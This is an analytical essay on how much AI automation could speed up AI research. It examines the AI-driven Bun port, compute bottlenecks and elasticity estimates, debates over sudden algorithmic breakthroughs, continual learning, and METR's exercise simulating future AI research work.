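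How much faster researchers shorten a project depends mostly on how long its experiments run. A run in the NanoGPT speedrun takes about a minute and a half, so the researcher's work takes up nearly all the time, and a 50-fold speed-up in that work could make the project almost 50 times as fast. If a three-month training run needs one month of work around it, the same speed-up makes the project only 1.3 times as fast. Fast researchers would therefore have reason to prefer questions that short experiments can answer. The simulation doesn't capture this, because its teams choose experiments by their value per week of work and ignore how long the experiments take to run.

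Lifland set the simulation's parameters so that a typical run without automation looked roughly realistic, and chose by hand how much each advance in AI would speed up the work. He and Kokotajlo consider the approach promising but had not explored it in detail before their 2025 forecast. The simulation helps show which quantities to measure, but it isn't evidence of how large the speed-up will be.

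### The port of Bun

The clearest published case of AI shortening a long project is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the Rust version has also been tested in practice. Willison reported in July that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had used it since mid-June, and that hardly anyone had noticed the change.

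Going from a year to 11 days is a 33-fold reduction in elapsed time. Most of it came from running many agents rather than from running each one faster. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, about 21 times as many workers as the three engineers. That leaves a factor of only 1.6 for each agent's greater speed and longer hours, or somewhat more if the average number of agents was well below 64. The agents wrote 690 million tokens in total, or about 11 tokens per second for each of the 64, which is close to the speed of human thought.

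The job was easy to divide, which let so many agents work at once. Bun's code was spread over 1,448 files, and agents could translate most of them separately once Sumner and Claude had written a guide to the conversion. But minutes after the agents started on the full set of files, some ran commands that interfered with others' unfinished work, and Sumner had to change their instructions.

The project's timeline also shows where waiting begins to matter. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the new code took about two days, and fixing the compilation errors took about 12 hours. Automated testing on the six supported platforms then ran from May 8 to May 14, more than half of the project's duration, as the agents fixed failures and reran the tests. Faster agents would have reduced the time spent fixing failures but not the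 time spent running tests.

Bun's tests are also the main reason to be cautious about applying this result to research. They check the program's behavior in more than a million places and don't depend on the language it is written in, so the agents could always tell whether they had succeeded. The agents were also copying a program that already worked. Some jobs at AI companies are similar, such as moving training code to a new type of chip, and AI could plausibly shorten those just as much. But a researcher looking for a better training method has no finished version to copy and may have to wait days or weeks to learn whether an idea works.

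OpenAI's account of its own research is more directly relevant, though it includes no measurements. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning, but are beginning to get through several rounds in a working day with the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is possible only if the experiments don't need the whole night to run, or if they consist largely of running the model itself, so that faster generation speeds them up too. AI companies presumably already have records of when each experiment started and finished and when the next one began, which would show how much of the time is spent waiting.

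## How far a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, however quickly they think. Skeptics of a fast takeoff accept that abundant labor would help at first, because researchers could plan every test carefully and drop the pointless ones. But they argue that once every test is well designed and worth running, the pace depends on the number of chips. Each discovery also takes more tests than the last, so on fixed hardware, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again. Tom Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and considers it the best one, though it doesn't convince him.

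### Where the ceiling lies

How much the shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that compute stays fixed and σ is below 1. In the CES function with equal weights on labor and compute, the pace of progress can then never exceed

ceiling = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

times the present pace. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated a σ of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had the same value, the ceiling would be 2^(0.7/0.3), or 5. A thousand times the labor would make progress 4.5 times as fast, and another thousandfold increase would add only 0.5 to that. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and the same two increases would make progress 32 times and then 1,000 times as fast.

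| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

σ makes little difference with ten times the labor, so the dispute over it is mostly about whether an early speed-up could grow into a very large one.

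Equal weights may overstate labor's contribution. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on researchers. With those weights, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 falls from 5 to 2.6. Even at σ = 1, a thousand times the labor makes progress only 10 times as fast.

Davidson argues that estimates from manufacturing overstate how much compute would bottleneck AI research. In the underlying data, the ratio of labor to capital often varies by only a factor of two or so, which is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Studies that cover longer periods tend to find higher values of σ. The economist Chad Jones suggests this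 is because firms eventually reorganize production around whatever they have plenty of. Reorganizing might take a factory years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

He also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labor, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, which would put σ between about 0.83 and 1. This is his weakest argument, because it infers σ from an intuition about the speed-up that σ is supposed to predict.

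### What AI companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate σ from AI companies' own choices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The size of the shift shows how easily one can replace the other:

compute per researcher = (wage / price of compute)^σ

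where each quantity is a multiple of its earlier value. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and wages stay the same, a company will use 10 times as much compute per researcher if σ is 1, 100 times as much if σ is 2, and about 3 times as much if σ is 0.5.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The 27 observations each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies increased their use of it by an even larger factor. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which means labor can easily make up for a shortage of compute. With equal weights on labor and compute, a thousand times the labor would make progress about 330 times as fast.

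But researchers may need to test their ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, and such tests take more compute as the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. They estimate σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

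The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper, training runs grow a thousandfold, wages don't change, and a company ends up using 100 times as much research compute per researcher. If we measure the input as compute, its price fell tenfold and its use per researcher rose 100-fold, so σ is 2. If we measure it as near-frontier experiments, the price rose 100-fold and the number per researcher fell only tenfold, so σ is 0.5. The second result is what one would expect if the company's researchers could do little without experiments.

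Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends entirely on changes in staff numbers, which include people who do no research. The higher estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. A value of 0.89 would cap progress, but only at around 325 times the present pace.

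Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. This favors the near-frontier version, but only weakly, because the figures for research compute are just a fixed fraction of those for training. Both versions also treat all researchers as equally good and equally fast. Companies have never been able to hire people who think 50 times as fast, so their past spending can't show how well such researchers would cope with few chips.

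### Whether researchers need near-frontier experiments

Davidson replies that researchers need experiments, and that better algorithms let them run more experiments with the same compute. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, a company can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. AI researchers who improved algorithms would therefore ease their own shortage of compute.

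More efficient algorithms don't let a company run more experiments if the experiments have to keep up with the largest models. A company that uses as much compute for experiments as for its largest training run can run 100 experiments if each uses 1% as much compute as that run. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, both the experiments and the final run produce better models, but the company can still run only 100 experiments unless it makes its largest run smaller, as Greenblatt suggested.

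Davidson cites the past ten years as evidence against this limit. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

However, some of that progress may have depended on growing training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that compared a modern language model, at different sizes, with a version that lacked the improvements made since 2017. Improvements that help equally at every scale added up to only a small gain. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improved performance greatly in large training runs but much less in small ones. If much of the past decade's progress came from methods that helped because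 companies kept using more compute, that progress is a poor guide to what would happen on fixed hardware.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reaches the related conclusion that the improvements which help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. If so, it would be harder for a company to make up for a shortage of chips with clever small tests.

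A method that helps more at large scale can still be detectable at small scale. Suppose a new method saves 2% of training compute on a tiny model, 4% on one trained with ten times the compute, and 8% on one trained with a hundred times. Researchers could spot the trend without training anything large. Companies already predict some properties of large models by extrapolating from smaller ones. Methods that do nothing until a model is big enough are harder to detect with small experiments. One researcher interviewed by Forethought gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

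The limit that computing power sets on the pace of research depends heavily on whether AI researchers would be better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests. If they could learn as much from tests a tenth the size, a company could run ten times as many with the same computing power, and the limit would be ten times as high. The current pace already reflects human researchers' skill at this, so only an improvement on that skill would raise the limit.

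Davidson also argues that a company short of compute for large experiments can still improve its AI with methods that need little compute, such as better tools and instructions for finished models, or more specialized training of existing models. One of Forethought's interviewees agreed that a lack of talent limits specialized training more than a lack of compute does. These methods would reduce the effect of the shortage, but nobody knows how much progress they allow, and they may run out of easy gains too.

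Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He expects compute to become a serious limit only in the later stages of that growth. The table above partly supports this. With a thousand times the labor, the shortage already cuts the speed-up by about a factor of three, from 32 times the present pace at σ = 1 to 10 times at σ = 0.83, but progress would still be extremely fast.

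### The length of training runs

Chan and colleagues treat the duration of long training runs as a separate limit from the supply of chips. If each generation of AI researchers had to come from a new three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, however good the researchers were at planning the next one. Each generation might be a bigger improvement than the last, but the company would have to wait three months for it.

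The company could probably avoid this by further training an existing model instead of starting again, or by using better algorithms to reach the same level in a shorter run. Rapid progress would make short runs more attractive. If algorithmic efficiency now doubles every six months and AI researchers made that ten times as fast, it would double about every 18 days. By the end of a three-month run, the company's newest methods would be about 30 times as efficient as the ones it started with. It could then train an equally capable model in about three days, so it would have done better to start later or do several short runs.

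This calculation assumes that researchers can trust new methods enough to use them in a large run immediately. If they have to confirm each method at full scale first, they again have to wait for those tests to finish. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much of a constraint training time would be on progress.

### What AI researchers expect

Researchers at AI companies know better than outsiders how often they wait for chips. The most relevant interviews are from March 2024, when Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading companies about a company that replaced each employee with 30 equally skilled AI copies, all working 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much labor. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main obstacle, but they disagreed widely about how much it would matter.

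| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Speed-up of experiments from running them at smaller scale where possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times (3 years of progress in 2) | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times (5 years in 18 months) | More than from fixing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 20 times (60 years in 3) | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times (3 years in about 4 months) | "Massively speeds things up" |
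| 5 | 3 times (3 years in 1) | 15–20% |

The two researchers who expected the most from small experiments also expected the fastest progress, and the two who expected the least from them expected the slowest. With only five people, this could be chance, but it suggests that people inside the companies also disagree about near-frontier experiments.

They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink over time. Researcher 4 thought that three years of progress would take about four months but that ten years of progress would take three or four years, so the speed-up would shrink from 10 times to about 3. Researcher 5 expected it to grow, from 3 times over the first three years of progress to between 5 and 10 times over ten. If the skeptics' objection is right, the speed-up should shrink, as Researcher 4 expected.

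The answers do little to narrow down σ. With equal weights and 900 times the labor, a speed-up of 2 corresponds to a σ of 0.5 and a speed-up of 20 to about 0.93. This conversion is rough because the interviewees were estimating AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from larger training runs. The scenario was also generous in letting the company's compute keep growing at its recent rate and in providing extra chips to run the AI researchers, so they didn't compete with experiments for hardware.

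For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers about automation more generally. All eight expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it could come up with hypotheses or analyze results. Three thought a shortage of compute might delay automation even once AI was capable enough, because companies might prefer to use their chips for experiments rather than AI agents. Only two expected AI to be writing and running experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. AI agents at leading companies were doing much of this work about two years later, so most of the group had underestimated what AI could do. The three who worried about compute could still be right, since more capable agents also produce more ideas to test.

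For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some of the 11 saw compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. Company employees know more about current research, but they have more reason to believe in its prospects.

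In ten of these interviews, researchers described a trade-off between using chips to serve customers and using them for research. If AI researchers became valuable enough, a company could turn away customers and use the freed chips for experiments. That would raise the ceiling once, by as much as the supply of experiment compute grew, but the company would lose the income it needs to buy more chips.

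### How to settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and comparing how many improvements they find. Companies' ordinary records are a poor way to measure the effect of compute, because the best researchers and most promising projects tend to get the most chips. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials to estimate σ.

Such a trial would be most informative if it varied labor as well as compute. Suppose an AI company gives the same research problem to small teams of agents and to teams ten times as large, and gives half the teams of each size ten times as much compute as the other half. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the larger teams would make 1.8 times as much progress as the smaller ones on the small compute budget, and 5.5 times as much on the large one. At σ = 1, they would make 3.2 times as much on either budget. If σ were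 above 1, extra agents would help more on the small budget, because they would make up for the missing compute. Agents that duplicated each other's work would make these differences smaller but wouldn't reverse them.

A trial with small models would not show whether the results carry over to large ones. To find out, the company could give each team the same total compute, but let some run only small tests and others a few large ones. It could then train a large model for each team, using that team's best method. If the methods from the teams with small tests did as well, near-frontier experiments would matter much less than skeptics think. Only a few companies could afford this, since the final comparison would require training runs close in size to the largest ones.

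Better records would help in the meantime. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would replace the fixed one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's estimate. Companies could also count, from past projects, how often a method that won in small tests failed in a large training run, and how often a method they rejected after small tests later proved useful at scale.

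## One advance that removes a bottleneck

The limits on AI research discussed so far, such as scarce judgment and scarce chips, could ease gradually. The third argument for a fast takeoff is that one limit might give way suddenly, making all the effort it had held back productive at once. In one version of this argument, somebody discovers a much better way for AI systems to learn. The other version needs no discovery, because AI takes over research tasks one by one until people are slowing down only the last task, and then none.

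### The debate over a missing ingredient

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI would overtake people. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find the few insights that general intelligence requires, and that its program could then improve itself from unimpressive to far beyond human in weeks or even days, on modest hardware. Hanson thought intelligence was mostly a collection of separate skills and knowledge, which many groups would build up gradually and copy from each other. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this as less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

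Language models fit neither picture well. One general method produced programs that can translate, write code and prove theorems, which counts against Hanson's picture of separate skills. But the method needed enormous computers, and several rival companies improved it fairly steadily, rather than one small team succeeding suddenly.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff. He doubted that there is a "secret sauce", an ingredient that turns a nearly useless AI into a transformative one, because past applications of AI had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked for historical examples of such an ingredient. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published conversation about the essay, Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' airplane, nuclear fission, DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, and the transformer. Each had forerunners, but he argued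 that forerunners with most of the right parts can have almost none of the effect. For example, nobody made a cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

In a nuclear pile, a small change in design can have a huge effect. Each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to 0.005% of the original if k is 0.999, but grows 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to have a similar threshold, above which each improvement leads to enough further improvement to sustain the process.

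Yudkowsky and Christiano both care most about the example of humans and chimpanzees. Evolution made fairly few changes to an ape's brain, and the resulting species could build spaceships. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can bring competence in many fields at once. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. If general ability is valuable, developers will accept a slow or expensive form of it early on, so the first general systems should be weak. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but doesn't think it would slow progress much, because a company that saw an exciting result could immediately put a hundred times the computing power into it.

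Christiano also expects surprises mainly in fields that few people have invested in. Computer Go advanced suddenly when DeepMind put a large team on a problem that had attracted much smaller efforts. He argued that in large industries, small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work. AI is now one of the largest industries in the world, which is a good reason to doubt that easy improvements to language models have gone unnoticed. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a different method exists, since nearly all the money goes into language models.

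### A brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such a method exists, since the human brain uses it. He sees the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, yet people have used this one design, unmodified, to master farming, physics and running companies. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence and that language models don't have it.

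In his view, language models get nearly all their ability by imitating human text. Imitation brings quick results but makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. Children can do without it. In Nicaragua, children who had not been exposed to a grammatical language created a sign language with its own grammar. A system that learned like this would have to start from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty would come before the system could do anything impressive. After that, the same way of learning that had brought it to human level would take it further.

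Byrnes therefore guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. In calendar time, he expects two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run passes both points. He thinks a single gaming chip could train a human-level system, probably in a couple of weeks. Takeoff would be fast because the remaining work was easy, even if AI did none of the research and nobody worked any faster than today.

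These numbers are guesses, and the gaming chip estimate depends on disputed theories of what the brain computes. Byrnes estimated that human-level AI of this kind was 5 to 25 years away.

Ryan Greenblatt gave the most detailed reply, in the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*. He expects people to find an inefficient version of the new method first and make it work by using a very large number of chips. He thinks a company with a big data center should be able to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers might also combine the early version with language models, so that its benefits would continue existing progress. Byrnes doubts this would work because he thinks adding imitation would hinder a brain-like learner.

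Byrnes asks what could hold the new method back for years once it was doing impressive work. Greenblatt points to computing efficiency. The first version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take about ten doublings of efficiency. That would take five years at today's pace of one doubling every six months, but only six months if AI had already made research ten times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that takeoff would last between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade.

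They also disagree about what AlphaZero's history implies. Greenblatt estimates from a closely related Go program that climbing 5.5 standard deviations, from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human, takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects each tenfold increase in computing power to bring a smaller gain of about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times more computing power.

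Another commenter argued that evolution keeps only changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that each helped a little. That suggests researchers would also see gradual gains. Someone replied that if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece, even though engineers improved the original in small steps.

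Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to show that a problem can remain unsolved for a long time despite a large reward for solving it. A proof found with AI settled the conjecture in November 2026. The example still shows that a valuable idea can stay hidden for more than a century, but it now also suggests that AI might find the next one. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines. If they can instead do much of the work of finding and developing a new method, 30 AI researchers working 50 times as fast as people would complete 30 person-years of work in about a week, plus the time needed for training runs.

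### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large jumps in an established trend are quite rare, which makes a hidden method for AI harder to believe in. The organization's survey of several dozen historical trends found only ten events, including nuclear weapons, that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

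Byrnes accepts that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years after they first became possible, with exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. AI Impacts also treats the first appearance of a new kind of product separately, because every such product starts from zero. Even if Byrnes argued that brain-like AI would be a new product, people would judge it by what it could do for a given amount of money or computing power, and language models have already established a trend in that.

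The survey is less reassuring about takeoff than it looks, because AI progress is so fast. At the current pace, a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would count as a jump of only five years. A century-long jump would require 200 doublings of efficiency at once, which is out of the question. But a five-year jump would be enough for a fast takeoff, and it would fall far short of the century that qualified the ten events in the survey, so we can't infer from the rarity of century-long jumps how often five-year ones happen.

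### Where algorithmic progress came from

The history of language models offers more direct evidence. The switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers accounts for most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could explain. An LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. The next biggest gain came from Chinchilla scaling. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and they learned to increase both together.

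| Change | Reduction in training compute at 2023 scale | Share of the explained gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are measured in doublings, so a change that halves the compute needed counts the same whenever it comes. An earlier estimate put the total gain for the period at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Even if all of that came from small improvements, the transformer would account for 59% of the total.

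This looks like strong support for the view that progress depends on a few key insights. But the transformer's advantage wasn't equally large at every scale. In the study's experiments, transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The reason is that a transformer's errors fall faster as compute grows. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove falls in proportion to compute^−α for the old design and compute^−β for the new one. To match the old design, the new one then needs less compute by a factor that grows as

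saving ∝ compute^(1 − α/β)

If α/β is 0.8, for example, each tenfold increase in compute makes the saving about 1.6 times as large. With a thousand times the compute, an eightfold saving would become a 32-fold saving. So a single idea could bring gains for years without a sudden jump, because companies were scaling up gradually.

The same reasoning suggests that a similar discovery would cause a larger jump today. The transformer arrived when training runs were small, and most of its benefit came later. If someone now found a design that was better in the same way, companies could try it in existing data centers and get much of the benefit as soon as they learned to train it. Small tests might not reveal its value, though, and the study raises the possibility that some methods that improve large models make small ones worse. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*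 concludes that such methods can support a plausible argument either for or against rapid progress from software alone.

The figure of 352 times is an extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so small errors in the measured slopes would become large when extended to a 2023 training run. The study also left out advances in reasoning and reinforcement learning. Some recent progress seems to have come from several ideas together. Josephson notes that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, while one of Meta's Llama models took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. He credits a combination of methods, the most effective of which work best at large scale.

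Many estimates of algorithmic progress also count better data, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer. Developers can improve data through a lot of ordinary work, without any single insight. Byrnes re-examined the sources of these gains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks the usual story of many small improvements is somewhat misleading, and that where it is true, it is because language models depend on data and compute in a way that a brain-like system wouldn't. The record of past progress can't settle this, because it includes only methods that people have found.

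### Learning on the job

The leading candidate for a missing capability today is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could use only what was in their training data or what someone had given them for the task at hand, and had no way to build up knowledge and skills over time. After six months on a project, a human researcher has a feel for which results to trust. An AI agent can leave notes for its successor, but whatever it didn't write down is lost, and the successor has to spend time reading the notes.

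If AI systems doing research could learn as people do and share what they had learned, the gain might be very large. Ten thousand copies working for one week would accumulate about 190 years of experience. Byrnes lists merging what different copies have learned as one advantage a brain-like AI would have over a brain. Much of that experience would be repetitive, but a company could give the copies different projects. Such systems would be harder to test, because one that failed an evaluation might work out the answer a week later.

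Companies may not need a new idea to get most of this. They can already collect records of what their agents did, turn them into training data and update the model. If a company did this every three months, a lesson would take about six and a half weeks on average to reach every copy. With weekly updates, it would take three and a half days, and instant learning would save little more. Greenblatt doesn't think it matters much whether an AI learns a skill through a general continual-learning algorithm or through practice environments that other AIs build for it, as long as the process is quick and cheap.

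Updates of this kind might not be enough. They work best where a company can produce many examples and check the answers, while people often learn from a single mistake. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that reinforcement learning can't turn a model trained by imitation into a continual learner, so developers would have to train for it from the start. Another thought it would take a different architecture. If either is right, continual learning could arrive suddenly, with a new method. These are readers' opinions, though, and better evidence is scarce. Toner and colleagues found few measures of how well AI systems pick up new skills as they work, and recommended developing more. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, agents still passed on their findings in written messages and summaries, which was enough to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

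### The last human task

Automation could also remove a bottleneck without any new way of learning. Suppose that AI research consists of 100 tasks, each of which takes up the same amount of people's time, and that progress requires all of them in fixed proportions. Doing more of one task doesn't make up for doing less of another. AI now takes over some of the tasks and does as much of them as anyone needs, so everyone moves to the tasks that remain. If a is the share of tasks automated, then

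pace of research = 1 / (1 − a)

With 90% of the tasks automated, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, and research goes ten times as fast. With 99% automated, it goes 100 times as fast.

| Share of tasks automated | Pace if extra people lose no efficiency | Pace if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 32 |

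The last few tasks to be automated therefore speed up research the most. Automating the first of 100 tasks speeds it up by about 1%, while going from 98 automated tasks to 99 doubles its pace. Once AI does all 100, the number of people no longer limits progress.

The middle column overstates the gain because it assumes that people are as productive in a crowd as in a small team. The last column uses the parallelization exponent, λ, to account for duplicated work, and most of the gain disappears. People also can't always move to the work that remains. If the final 1% of the work is choosing research directions and only a tenth of the staff can do it well, automating the other 99% makes research at most ten times as fast. The more specialized a company's engineers are, the less it gains from freeing them up. If a shortage of chips for experiments caps research at 32 times today's pace, human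 labor stops being the limit once AI has taken over about 97% of the tasks, and automating the rest doesn't make research any faster.

Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe tried to work out which tasks would remain. They sorted AI research into four levels, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and at the top strategy and leadership, which includes setting priorities and coordinating the work. The higher tasks usually take more experience and a longer view. They also tend to be "messy": the goal is vague, much depends on context or on other people, and the result is hard to judge. AI companies have made the most progress on tasks that they can specify and check, so success at the lower levels doesn't guarantee success at the higher ones.

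Participants in the July 2025 workshop knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Tests of research taste have since covered part of the third rung, where the best models can match experts on well-defined problems. Toner and colleagues warn that data on the highest rung may not appear until shortly before AI automates everything. As a partial substitute, they suggest tracking how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

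The list of tasks may also grow, which the calculation above leaves out because it treats the 100 tasks as fixed. In Toner and colleagues' "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research could become much faster, but people would remain central to it. For instance, a company that automated all of today's coding might then need people to decide which of ten thousand finished experiments deserved attention.

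### METR's exercise

METR ran a two-hour exercise to find out what people would be left doing (Kwa, 2026). A manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real projects, and pretended to have AI systems with a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning a 50% chance of completing a checkable task that takes a skilled person that long. The systems had an 80% chance of completing a 40-hour task. Everyone else in the game had only the best real systems, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Each half day took 15 minutes to play. The players wrote down what they and their AI agents did each hour, and Kwa decided how well the agents had done on tasks that were hard to check.

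METR expected real systems to reach this level 12 to 18 months later. In November 2026 it put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach 200 hours in just over ten months, which is close to the original forecast.

Most of the players thought they had got through their work 3 to 5 times as fast as they would have with the AI of February 2026. Kwa warns that they may have been too optimistic about how much they would really have finished. A time horizon 17 times as long had made them perhaps 3 times as fast, so

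speed-up = (increase in time horizon)^0.39

The higher estimate of 5 times would give an exponent of 0.57. Either way, most of the improvement in the AI systems did not turn into faster work.

The players ran short of attention first. Agents carried out ideas as soon as someone thought of them, so people spent their time deciding what they wanted and making sense of the results. On the second simulated day, one researcher was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Agents could do about 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score. People therefore had to plan their days around having such a task ready by evening. Tom Cunningham, another player, compared his role to running a research lab and thought junior staff would struggle to contribute.

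They also had to wait for other people. Kwa sketched a future METR project that would take about 42 days, or roughly 1,000 hours, with only about 8 hours of work by agents (not counting the evaluations themselves). Making the agents infinitely fast would therefore shorten the project by less than 1%. Agents would build the test in three hours, which would have taken people more than two weeks in 2024. But the project would still include 10 days of waiting for access to an unreleased model, 10 days of training other models and 14 days for an AI company to review the findings, some of them overlapping.

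METR's delays probably overstate those that would remain in AI research, because an AI company has its own models and wouldn't need to ask another company for access. Other delays, such as waiting for training runs and for data from human volunteers or contractors, would be much the same. Kwa suggests repeating the game with AI research as the subject.

Cunningham noticed that people can partly get around a bottleneck by predicting its output. An agent could guess what a manager would say about a draft, or how a survey or benchmark would turn out, and the researcher could revise the work before requesting the actual review or running the actual test. Suppose a report normally goes through four rounds of review that take five days each. If good guesses made two of the rounds unnecessary, the team would save ten days without the reviewers working any faster. Kwa also expects researchers to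 start long experiments before they know whether they need them. This saves time but uses more chips, so it helps less where chips are already scarce.

### Whether bottlenecks fall one at a time

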